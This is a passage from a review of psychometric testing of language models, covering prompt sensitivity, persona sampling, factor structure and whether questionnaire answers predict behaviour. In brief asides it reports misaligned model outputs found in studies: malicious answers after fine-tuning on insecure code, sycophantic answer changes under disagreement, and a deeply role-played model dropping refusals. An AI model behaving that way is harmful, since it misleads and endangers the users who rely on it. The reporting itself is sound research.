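Meyer and colleagues gave ten proprietary models the personality items on 15 April 2026 and the risk tasks on 27 May. If a company changed the model behind a name between those dates, the two sets of answers came from different weights. Researchers can avoid this problem with the study's 46 open models by keeping a copy of the weights. Reporting the dates helps, because a product's name alone doesn't identify the model tested.

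### Are different models alike enough?

How much different models resemble each other is an empirical question. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2, on seven questionnaires. Each model completed them five times in Chinese and five times in English. The models differed on 19 of the 20 dimensions measured, and repeated runs of one model were much more similar than runs of different models.

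Strict homogeneity therefore fails among these models, as it does among people. The items might still vary together in the same way within each model, but five runs in each language are far too few to tell. Homogeneity usually fails among personas too, because researchers deliberately write the prompts to make some characters more extraverted than others.

Shao and colleagues tested models through programming interfaces and supplied their own instructions, including how an AI should apply the items to itself. Each individual in their study is therefore a set of weights combined with those instructions. The researchers describe their results as signatures of models as deployed, but the chatbot a customer opens on a phone may have a different system prompt and give different answers.

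### Hard cases

Meyer and colleagues count Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, two sizes of one model family, as two respondents because they are "distinct trained systems". An alternative is to merge models that answer alike, but the count would then depend on the questionnaire. In Shao and colleagues' results, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite were clearly different. Flash failed to give a valid answer to 16.84% of the items, compared with 1.94% for Flash-Lite. Merging by similarity would make the Claude models one individual and the Gemini models two, and the next questionnaire might separate the Claude models. Counting by weights treats models like identical twins, who are still two people even if they fill in a questionnaire the same way. Related models do, however, add less information to a sample than unrelated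 ones.

It is harder to decide whether a base model and its tuned version are one individual. A base model has been trained on a large body of text, but a company has not yet trained it further to act as an assistant. Someone could regard the two as one individual at different ages, and some structure survives the tuning. Lu and colleagues identified the direction of internal activity that is typical of the assistant in tuned versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. When they pushed the base models in that direction, the models produced more helpful characters and agreeable traits. But if the two versions are one individual, Molenaar's objection about learning applies in full, because tuning is meant to change how the model answers.

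The amount of tuning is a poor guide to whether a model is still the same individual. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on just 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It is safer to count every version as a new individual and then test how closely its answers match the old one's.

The difference between base and tuned models also matters for the choice Sühr and colleagues posed. A base model has learned to continue texts by many writers. Two samples from it might continue a questionnaire as two different people would, so it is fairly natural to treat the model as a population. Tuning concentrates the model on one character, the assistant, so repeated samples look more like one respondent's answers with some noise. In Sühr and colleagues' study, answers without personas varied too little for a factor analysis,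 even at higher temperatures. Meyer and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show how base models would answer.

The same weights can also run under two system prompts. Major providers now offer models with distinct personality modes, as Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) note in *Machine individuality*. A cheerful mode and a blunt mode are one individual in two situations if the weights are the individual, but two individuals if the product or the persona is.

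Even a change of language can greatly affect a model's responses. Kimi-K2 failed to give a valid answer to 34.06% of Shao and colleagues' items in English but only 6.45% in Chinese. Few people would count a bilingual person as two individuals because of a gap like that, and it would be odd to count Kimi-K2 as two.

Whether a personality mode counts as a different individual depends partly on how far the change extends. Beckmann and Butlin report that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. The first case is easy to see as one individual playing a part. There is more reason to speak of a different individual in the second, because the prompt has changed behaviour we might have expected it to leave alone.

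A customer choosing between a model's cheerful and blunt modes can reasonably compare them as two products. But a claim that the underlying model is agreeable is about the weights, and a score from one mode is a single observation of how the weights behave. Supporting that claim requires answers under many other prompts, including rewordings of the same question.

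## Variation across repeated answers and prompt wordings

The easiest way to get more rows of data from one model is to ask it the same questions again. A researcher can collect a thousand completed questionnaires in an afternoon, and they will differ somewhat because the software usually draws each answer at random. A factor analysis program can then extract factors from them, but the meaning of those factors depends on how the researcher presented the items and what changed from one questionnaire to the next.

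### Separate conversations make the answers independent

Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate from 1 to 5 how well "talkative" and "reserved" describe it. Each item goes into a new conversation under the same prompt $c$, and the answers are $x$ and $y$. The model can't see its answer to one item when it answers the other, and the software makes a separate random draw for each. The probability of any pair of answers is therefore

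$$P(x, y \mid c) = P(x \mid c)\,P(y \mid c)$$

and it follows that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y \mid c) = 0$$

This holds whatever the model is like. A model with a well-organised personality and a model that picks numbers at random both give a covariance of zero. To make completed questionnaires out of such answers, the researcher has to pair them up, and any pairing is as good as another. The third answer to "talkative" has no more to do with the third answer to "reserved" than with the ninetieth. (The draws do have to be independent. If the software reused one random number for every item, the answers could rise and fall together for that reason alone.)

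With 1,000 questionnaires, the estimated correlations would still differ slightly from zero, with a standard error of about 0.03, and any factors extracted from them would reflect only chance. Sometimes an item's correlations with other items are undefined because its score never changes. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and answered a clinical questionnaire. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 separate runs gave the same score.

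In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so researchers could not use it to tell how accurate the grader was. Zhu points out that repeated draws under one prompt measure only sampling randomness, so researchers have to vary the prompt's wording to find out whether a grader's decisions depend on it.

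### The choice of prompts determines the correlation

When the researcher uses several prompts, still with a new conversation for every item, the overall covariance has two parts, as it did for people:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \text{average over } c \text{ of } \mathrm{Cov}(x, y \mid c) + \mathrm{Cov}_c\big(\mu_x(c), \mu_y(c)\big)$$

Here $\mu_x(c)$ and $\mu_y(c)$ are the model's expected answers under prompt $c$. The first part is zero, as just shown, which leaves only the covariance of the expected answers over the prompts the researcher chose.

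The table shows two invented pairs of prompts for the same model.

| Prompt | Expected answer to "talkative" | Expected answer to "reserved" |
|---|---|---|
| Play a lively host | 5 | 1 |
| Play a quiet librarian | 2 | 4 |
| No character, options labelled 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 |
| No character, options labelled A to E | 4 | 4 |

For the two characters, the average answers are 3.5 for "talkative" and 2.5 for "reserved". The host is 1.5 above the first average and 1.5 below the second, and the librarian is the reverse, so the covariance is $1.5 \times (-1.5) = -2.25$. For the two answer formats, both averages are 3.5, and both answers are 0.5 above average in one format and 0.5 below in the other, so the covariance is $+0.25$. "Talkative" and "reserved" therefore look like opposites when the character changes, as they are in people, but like signs of the same thing when the answer format changes.

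The covariance is −1 if the researcher uses all four prompts equally often, and zero if the two character prompts together make up a tenth of the conversations. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so a factor analysis of such data describes the model only in combination with a particular mix of prompts.

Random draws add variance to each item but no covariance between items, so they weaken any existing correlation and can't create one. Across the two answer formats, each item has a variance of 0.25 and the correlation is 1. If the draws add a variance of 0.75 to each item, the correlation falls to 0.25. Averaging 30 draws per prompt would raise it to about 0.91. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a survey of 50 models, kept the random draws on the grounds that any structure it found would then be understated.

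### When the model can see its earlier answers

Researchers often put the whole questionnaire into one conversation. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, offers two ways to do this besides asking each item in a new context. The items can follow one another as separate turns, or the model can receive them all at once and answer them in a single response. In both cases, the second answer can depend on the first:

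$$P(x, y \mid c) = P(x \mid c)\,P(y \mid c, x)$$

The covariance between two ratings under one prompt can be nonzero if the second rating depends on the first. Suppose a model rates "talkative" as 4 or 2 with equal probability. If it then rates "reserved" consistently with that answer, giving 2 after a 4 and 4 after a 2, the covariance is −1. If it instead repeats the previous number, the covariance is +1.

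People also remember their earlier answers, and some try to be consistent. But a person was presumably talkative to some degree before opening the questionnaire, whereas in this example the questionnaires differ only in the first random draw.

Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, used a design between these extremes. Six open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, each completed a 32-item humour questionnaire 1,000 times with one prompt wording. Each item came with the previous five questions and answers. In people, the items form four factors, including humour that strengthens friendships and humour at other people's expense. Münker compared the pattern of item correlations in each model with the pattern in 1,071 people, on a scale where 1 means proportional patterns and 0 means no similarity. The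 six models scored between −0.07 and 0.16, while samples of 100 people scored 0.82 on average when compared with each other.

The design can't establish Münker's conclusion that the models represent psychological constructs in fundamentally different ways from people. With one fixed prompt, the correlations can come only from the earlier answers the model can see. Even a model that organised humour exactly as people do could produce correlations near zero, because nothing in the design would make it more inclined to joke in one questionnaire than in another. If the correlations were pure noise, most of the similarities would fall within about 0.09 of zero, and four of the six do. The other two, Mistral 123B at 0.13 and Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.16, may reflect the visible answers. The items rotate through the four kinds of humour, so the model could see its answer to the previous item of the same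 kind.

A model can also be consistent because it recognises what a questionnaire measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gave models an item and the definition of a construct, and asked whether the item measured that construct. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models' average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 depending on the questionnaire. A model that recognises "reserved" as the opposite of "talkative" can answer a questionnaire consistently without having a lasting tendency to be either.

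### How far instructions and option symbols move the answers

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how much a model's answers shift in response to changes that shouldn't matter. They tested 13 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families. The largest had 14 billion parameters, so all were much smaller than the strongest models of December 2026.

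For each item of a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, Schwager and colleagues combined five characters with five versions each of the character description, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols, giving $5^5 = 3{,}125$ prompts per item. The symbols were 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, and x1 to x5. They calculated the probability that the model gave to each option instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise could not affect the results.

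One study compared the answers to two prompts using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many scale points it moves. If one prompt always produces a 3 and another always produces a 4, the distance is 1. For prompts that kept the same character and should have had the same meaning, the average distance ranged from 0.50 for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the character description did.

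Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explained, and combined the results into an artifact share:

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\text{variation explained by the four kinds of rewording}}{\text{that variation} + \text{variation explained by the character}}$$

If the rewordings explain 25% of the variation and the character explains 20%, the artifact share is $25/45$, or about 56%. The share was above 50% for most models and most items. The character explained more of the variation in the larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters some items still had a share above 50%.

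The artifact share depends heavily on which characters the researchers pick. One character, Antonia Crockett, is a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga and puts off reviewing her finances. That description gives little basis for judging whether she starts quarrels. A set that included a furious hermit and a cheerful host would probably have given a lower share for the same models. Different versions of a description also don't always mean the same thing. In one version of Antonia's, putting off a financial review becomes "the heavy weight of economic pressure", which could reasonably change an answer about worrying. But the largest effects came from instructions and symbols, and it is hard to argue that labelling an option "D" instead of "4" should affect how talkative a respondent is.

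These results show the size of the shifts, but a factor analysis depends on how items vary together, so the direction of the shifts matters too. If a new set of symbols raises the answers to both "talkative" and "reserved", it creates the positive covariance of the second pair in the table, which Meyer and colleagues treat as a sign of response bias.

### Question order and conversation history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of such instability, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They collected over 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. The models answered questionnaires on the Big Five and the "dark triad" (manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy), with the questions in 250 orders and 100 paraphrased versions. Most runs used a temperature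 of 0, which removes the randomness, so the differences between those runs came from the prompts.

In the version of their paper published in March 2026, Tosato and colleagues report that larger models were more consistent, but even the answers of those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Replacing items written for people with items about chatbots, such as "I generate lengthy, detailed responses" for "Is talkative", did not make the answers more stable.

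The order of the questions affected the answers only when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, because at a temperature of 0 a model that sees each question alone gives the same answer whatever came before. Keeping the history made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent across paraphrased versions, but it made the four larger ones more consistent. The larger models may be better at matching what they have already said. If so, their greater consistency comes partly from the earlier answers in the conversation and would not carry over to a new one.

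Step-by-step reasoning also increased variability in some comparisons, because the models justified their answers differently from run to run. However, the reasoning experiments used a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling probably contributed to the variability.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models lack the "architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". That goes well beyond their evidence, which is questionnaire answers, not behaviour. They also didn't give people the questionnaires in 250 orders, so it is unclear how much steadier a person would be. They do show that a trait score from a single order and wording can differ noticeably from the average over many orders and wordings.

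### Do the variations predict what a model does?

If a model's agreeableness really rises and falls with its settings, its behaviour should change along with its answers. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this within each of 11 models from 2024 or 2025, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two Qwen models.

The 27 settings combined three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts. The system prompts were very similar: an empty prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". Kocielnik and colleagues used a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a second kind of questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. The items in the second kind name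 the behaviour, as in "I intend to flip cards carefully".

For most tasks, the second questionnaire asked about two opposite policies, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain. With 27 settings and two policies, each model provided about 54 observations per task. The Big Five questionnaire doesn't mention a policy, so it provided only about 27. With 27 observations, true correlations of 0.20 would make about 15 of the 88 Big Five results significant, compared with about 27 results if there were 54 observations. Even 15 is far more than the 3 that were significant.

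To separate changes within a model from differences between models, Kocielnik and colleagues fitted

$$y_{mi} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{within}}\,(x_{mi} - \bar{x}_m) + \beta_{\text{between}}\,\bar{x}_m + \varepsilon_{mi}$$

where $x_{mi}$ is model $m$'s trait score under setting $i$, $\bar{x}_m$ is its average score and $y_{mi}$ is its behaviour. For the eight combinations of trait and task, $\beta_{\text{within}}$ lay between −0.05 and 0.05 and was never significant. Knowing that a model had described itself as more agreeable than usual didn't help to predict whether it would give way more than usual.

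Some between-model coefficients were large. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks ($\beta_{\text{between}} = 0.63$, where a positive value means the effect was in the expected direction). Models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what psychologists would expect. With only 11 models, neither result is secure, but trait scores may still help to compare models.

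The questionnaire on specific behaviour did much better. The table shows average correlations within models, using attitude for honesty and intention for the other tasks.

| Task | What the model does | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Answers factual questions, rates its confidence, then rates it again | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, sees someone disagree, then answers again | 0.47 | −0.07 |
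| Risk-taking | Decides how many cards to turn over, with rewards and penalties | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Associates words with social groups | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The negative result for implicit bias means that models gave more stereotyped answers under the conditions in which they had stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes. The averages also hide large differences between models. Across all the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

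These correlations are limited evidence that a model's intentions and behaviour vary together, because two of the conditions were policies that the researchers had written into the questionnaire. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the observations form two separate clusters, one for each policy, and the correlation comes mostly from the difference between them. Intention and behaviour also rose together under the same policy only in the card game. Kocielnik and colleagues compared how much the two policies changed intention with how much they changed behaviour under each setting, and found a correlation of 0.46 for the card game and −0.02 for sycophancy.

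Separating the conversations shows how much the questionnaire influenced behaviour. After questions about judging independently, the models almost never changed their answer to a dilemma. They changed it 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 55% of the time without a questionnaire. Their stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly stable from one conversation to another, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour was not. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour.

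Even completing the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions none of the tasks, changed the models' behaviour considerably. They gave way in 17% of the dilemmas instead of 55% and turned over 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. But the differences between their questionnaire scores predicted almost nothing about how they behaved.

### Moods, situations or measurement error?

People's personality states also change from hour to hour, so variation in a model's answers isn't by itself evidence against a stable trait. Some of the variation looks like a response to circumstances. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that trait scores hardly varied over five trials under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt described a location or a life event. The shifts were limited in ordinary models and much larger in some systems of cooperating agents, especially AutoGen.

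A model's answers can also be consistent within one questionnaire but change when it completes the questionnaire again. In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, items on the same Big Five trait varied together across the 27 settings. Their internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, had medians of 0.69 to 0.85 across the models. Yet when a model completed the questionnaire again in another conversation with identical settings, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from only 0.01 for openness to 0.10 for neuroticism.

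Kocielnik and colleagues argue that measurement noise can't explain why the Big Five failed to predict behaviour, because the scores were internally consistent. But they gave all 44 items in one block, so the model's first few answers could have influenced the rest. The answers within each questionnaire would then be consistent with each other, even if the first few had varied by chance. For agreeableness, the correlation between two runs was 0.07, so the settings account for only about 7% of the variance in the scores. Even if the settings affected agreeableness and behaviour in perfectly matching ways, the scores could not correlate with behaviour in a separate conversation at more than $\sqrt{0.07}$, or about 0.26.

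There is little evidence that the tone of a questionnaire is a brief mood, although it affects many answers at once and disappears with the conversation. A person's irritable mood usually affects what the person does next, but here the Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour even in the same conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared eight models' numerical ratings of their own states, such as interest, with estimates from probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the same states from a model's internal activity. If the ratings reflected those states, two ratings should be correlated because the states are. In four of the six pairs of ratings, the correlation between the probe estimates couldn't explain the correlation between the ratings.

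The case for measurement error is strongest for changes with no psychological content, such as new option symbols. People also react to the format of a survey, for instance to the order of the options, and psychologists treat those reactions as error. In generalizability theory, a branch of test theory, what counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to know. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory concerns how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Someone who wants to know how talkative a model is in general would accept either set of symbols, so the difference between them is error. But hostile and friendly users are not interchangeable if the researcher is studying how the model reacts to hostility.

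Researchers can separate the two kinds of variation by presenting every situation in every format. In this invented example, they again give the model each item in a new conversation.

| Situation and format | "Talkative" | "Reserved" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty user, options 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Chatty user, options A to E | 5 | 3 |
| Curt user, options 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Curt user, options A to E | 3 | 5 |

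Over all four rows, the covariance is −0.75. Averaging over the formats gives (4.5, 2.5) with the chatty user and (2.5, 4.5) with the curt one, a covariance of −1. Averaging over the users gives (3, 3) and (4, 4), a covariance of +0.25. These two covariances add up to the total because changing the format has the same effect with both users. If the letters raised the answers only with the chatty user, the researcher would also have to account for that interaction. Schwager and colleagues found that much of the variation in their data came from such interactions, and their shares for the separate parts of the prompt did not account for it.

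With many situations instead of two, researchers would have a table of covariances among all the items instead of the single −1, and its factors would describe how this model's answers change together from one situation to another. This is like one student's diary, except that the researcher picks the situations. The table still covers only one respondent, so it can't replace a sample of different people. To get differences between respondents from a single model, researchers have to make it answer in the role of many different characters.

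## Variation across personas

Researchers can quickly get a sample of respondents from one language model by prompting it to play different characters, called personas. They write or generate, say, 500 character descriptions, put one before each copy of a questionnaire, and record the answers as 500 rows of data. A factor analysis of these data then shows the dimensions along which the characters differ.

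Some researchers have found the Big Five across personas, and others have found no such clear structure. The result depends on which characters they chose, as it would with any set of prompts. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the dimensions might describe how the model is organised or only what it has learned about people.

### Results from the GPT-4 generation

Sühr and colleagues gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to Llama 2 70B. Each model answered as 100 briefly described characters, such as a vegan who works in marketing, does yoga every day and meditates a lot. It answered as each character twice, once with each item in a new conversation and once with the whole questionnaire in one conversation. In a third run, without personas, the researchers fixed the first answer at one of the five options and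 let the model answer the other 59 items.

In people, the items of each trait load mainly on a component of their own, with opposite signs for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. None of the three models produced this pattern in any run. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between the two kinds of item.

Sühr and colleagues then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well the data fit a model that specifies in advance which items load on which factor. On an index where 0.95 or more is acceptable, the five-factor model scored 0.58 for GPT-4 with the whole questionnaire in one conversation and 0.53 with separate conversations. It scored between 0.24 and 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. But it scored only 0.71 for people, on a different Big Five questionnaire, so failing this test does not by itself distinguish language models from people. The sample was also small, with 1,770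 correlations to estimate from 100 characters.

The same data show that a reliability score can be misleading. Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the items of a scale correlate more strongly, averaged 0.94 for Llama 2 in one conversation, compared with 0.87 for people, but the factor model fitted Llama 2's answers very badly. Alpha can be high even when the items correlate for a reason unrelated to the trait.

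Sühr and colleagues also measured response bias on a 50-item questionnaire that the models answered without personas. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, they subtracted the average for those items from the average for forward-keyed items. The difference should be near zero, as it was for most of the million people in their comparison. It was 0.6 points for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of people, and about 1.5 points for the other two models. These models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

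*The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (2024), by de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, had a much clearer result. The researchers had GPT-4 generate 2,000 personas, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and three brief statements. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo then completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire for each persona, with all ten items in one prompt in random order. The researchers averaged ten repetitions and found five components. Every item loaded at least 0.84 in absolute value on its own component and at most 0.21 on any other.

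The correlations between traits were less like those found in people. Extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at −0.26 across the personas, compared with +0.21 in earlier research on people. Neuroticism and openness correlated at +0.29 across the personas, but slightly negatively in people. The ten-item questionnaire also makes five components easy to get, because it has two items per trait and most pairs are near opposites, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". A model that gives opposite answers to opposite statements and treats the five topics as mostly unrelated will produce five components.

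### Longer questionnaires and newer models

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, including GPT-4o, one of the newest. They used a 300-item questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each model answered as 1,250 simulated respondents, created by combining 50 short biographies with five item instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options. The models answered each item separately.

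The main question was whether two tests of the same trait agreed. Across the simulated respondents, scores from the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a version of PaLM tuned to follow instructions. For base models, the average correlation was close to zero.

Serapio-García and colleagues considered factor analysis inappropriate for these data, partly because the 1,250 personas were copies of 50 biographies with changed instructions, not randomly varying individuals. They ran one anyway, as an exploration. Over 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. This is compatible with the 0.90, because each trait score in the long questionnaire averages 60 items, and an average can be accurate even if many of its items also reflect other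 traits.

Other researchers replace invented characters with "digital twins", personas built from a real person's answers to other questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a dataset of 2,058 Americans and had four models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) predict each person's answers to the 44-item inventory. Zhang and Ma tried seven versions of the persona descriptions, from demographic facts alone to everything in the dataset except the Big Five answers.

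Zhang and Ma analysed the answers as networks of items and looked for clusters. The items formed the same five clusters in Gemma's twins as in people under all seven versions, in gpt-oss's under four, in DeepSeek's under three and in Qwen's under one. Most of the other comparisons matched only after they removed some items. Even where the clusters matched, more than half of the items had significantly different loadings (how strongly an item connects to its cluster) in twins and people, often stronger in the twins. A second dataset, with 702 people and a different questionnaire, gave less clear results, but even the people's answers did not form five clean clusters in that dataset.

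Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, measured the resemblance more directly, with the Tucker congruence between human and model loadings. For a factor with loadings $\lambda_j^H$ in people and $\lambda_j^S$ in simulated respondents, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^H \lambda_j^S}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^H)^2 \, \sum_j (\lambda_j^S)^2}}$$

Tucker's congruence coefficient equals 1 when one set of loadings is a positive multiple of the other. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more mean the factors are practically the same.

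Milano and Marocco's paper is from November 2026, but they used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B. In the ordinary persona condition, the prompt gave a level for each of the Big Five, either in words like "very high" or as numbers. In the trained condition, a small additional network supplied the persona, and the prompt's text didn't mention it. The researchers scored 15,775 people on the five factors, then trained the network to convert each person's scores into signals that steer the language model towards that person's answers. They left the language model's own weights unchanged. Then they drew new sets of five scores from the human distribution and had the model answer items that they hadn't used in training.

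| Information about the respondent | 20 items left out of training | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Trait levels in words | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Trait levels as numbers | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Trained conditioning | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first four rows are for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Averaged over five training runs, the trained condition reached a congruence of 0.85 on the left-out items with Qwen and 0.87 with Llama. Neuroticism was the weakest factor, at about 0.75, although the two halves of the human sample agreed on it almost perfectly. The top row is best read as the chance level. Its true covariances are zero, as they are for any independent draws under one prompt, and its congruence comes from matching human factors to whichever random factors resemble them most.

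### Why the studies disagree

Some descriptions contain much more information about a character's traits than others. Those of Sühr and colleagues' vegan and Schwager and colleagues' Antonia Crockett give few clues. Their expected answers to the agreeableness items will be close to everyone else's, so if each item is asked in a separate conversation, the answers to those items will hardly vary together. De Winter and colleagues' personas included much more informative statements, such as "Quiet person who loves puzzles". Zhang and Ma's twins predicted people's answers nearly as well from the information most closely related to the Big Five as from everything available, but much less well from demographic facts.

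If all the items share a conversation, the model can also compensate for a persona description with little detail by matching its earlier answers. In Sühr and colleagues' study, the five-factor model fitted all three language models' answers slightly better when the items shared a conversation. Shared context probably helped more in de Winter and colleagues' study, since GPT-4 Turbo could see both items for each trait at once.

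The models' abilities also matter. With the same personas and items, GPT-4 came closer to the human structure than GPT-3.5 did. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the average correlation between the two questionnaires rose from 0.69 for Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters to 0.90 with 540 billion. Milano and Marocco tried ordinary persona prompts only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so their low figures don't show that such prompts work poorly in general. But newer models are not reliably better. Qwen 3.5 Plus, which is much newer than GPT-4, matched the human clusters under only one of Zhang and Ma's seven versions.

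The studies also set different standards. Gemma's twins meet a standard of five clusters with the right items in them, but not one of equal loadings. Nobody seems to have given the strongest models of December 2026 a long questionnaire with rich descriptions and separate conversations, so it is unclear how closely persona prompts alone can match the human loadings.

### What the model knows about people

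A closer match would not answer the main objection to this method, that the factors may reflect only what the model has learned about differences between people. A hypothetical model could have no traits of its own but have learned exactly how people of every description answer questionnaires. Its expected answer for a character would be the average answer of real people who fit the character's description. Across real people, two items covary partly because these averages differ between descriptions, and partly because people who fit the same description still differ. If each description were as common among the personas as among people, the model would reproduce the first part of this covariance even when each item was asked in a separate conversation. In a shared conversation, it could also reproduce the second part by predicting each answer from the earlier ones. It would then pass every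 factor-analytic test, even though the factors would describe differences between people. Similarly, a good novelist's characters might differ along the Big Five without showing how the novelist's own personality is organised.

Zhang and Ma's results for Gemma look like a case of this. Gemma's twins formed the five human clusters even when the descriptions contained only demographic facts, which made its predictions of individual answers much less accurate. The clusters therefore can't have depended on detailed information about each person. They more likely came from what Gemma had learned about which answers usually go together, especially since the prompt listed the questionnaire's items together.

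People hold beliefs about which traits go together, for instance that a generous person is probably also friendly. Psychologists have long studied these beliefs under the name "implicit personality theory". In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), Geng, Abend and colleagues looked for similar associations between traits inside Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from 2024. To measure the associations in people, they used 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave", and calculated how each pair of scales correlated across 2,000 characters.

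The researchers had Qwen respond to everyday scenarios as characters from either end of a scale, and recorded its internal activity. They took the difference between the average activity for the two ends as the direction for that scale, then measured how similar each pair of the 385 directions was. These similarities had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ones, and of 0.71 after the researchers excluded pairs of scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable. Including famous characters' names in the prompts raised the correlation, but a version without names, on 220 of the scales, still reached 0.64.

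This is good evidence that the model has absorbed the structure of human impressions, but that structure does not look especially like the Big Five. Two dimensions, intellectual competence and social warmth, accounted for 59% of the variance among the directions, and each of the others accounted for less than 10%. In the 1960s, psychologists had found the same two dimensions in people's impressions of each other. De Winter and colleagues likewise caution that finding five components doesn't show that the Big Five is the dominant structure in GPT-4, because another personality test might have brought out its own dimensions just as clearly.

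*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) tested whether models can use such knowledge to predict a real person's answers to six questionnaires from their answers to another one. The people were 272 Taiwanese students, and the models were 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations between scales well, but exaggerated it. For the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B, the slope relating the model's correlations to the human ones was 1.53, so a difference of 0.20 between two human correlations became about 0.31. For the smallest tuned model, the slope was 0.52.

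Any good guesser would produce some of this exaggeration, so not all of it need be stereotyping. Suppose extraversion and loneliness correlate at −0.4 in people. The best linear guess at someone's loneliness from extraversion alone is a fixed multiple of their extraversion score, so the guesses correlate at −1 with extraversion. They leave out everything about loneliness that extraversion doesn't predict. The models had more than one score, which makes the effect less extreme. The same mechanism may help explain why Zhang and Ma's twins had stronger loadings than people and varied less.

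Hsu and colleagues also compared internal directions for 16 subscales with the human correlations. The match was strongest in Qwen 2.5 14B after tuning, at 0.66, and no base model exceeded 0.14. But the base version of Qwen 2.5 14B still exaggerated the correlations, with a slope of 1.28, so models don't need this kind of internal structure to make the inferences.

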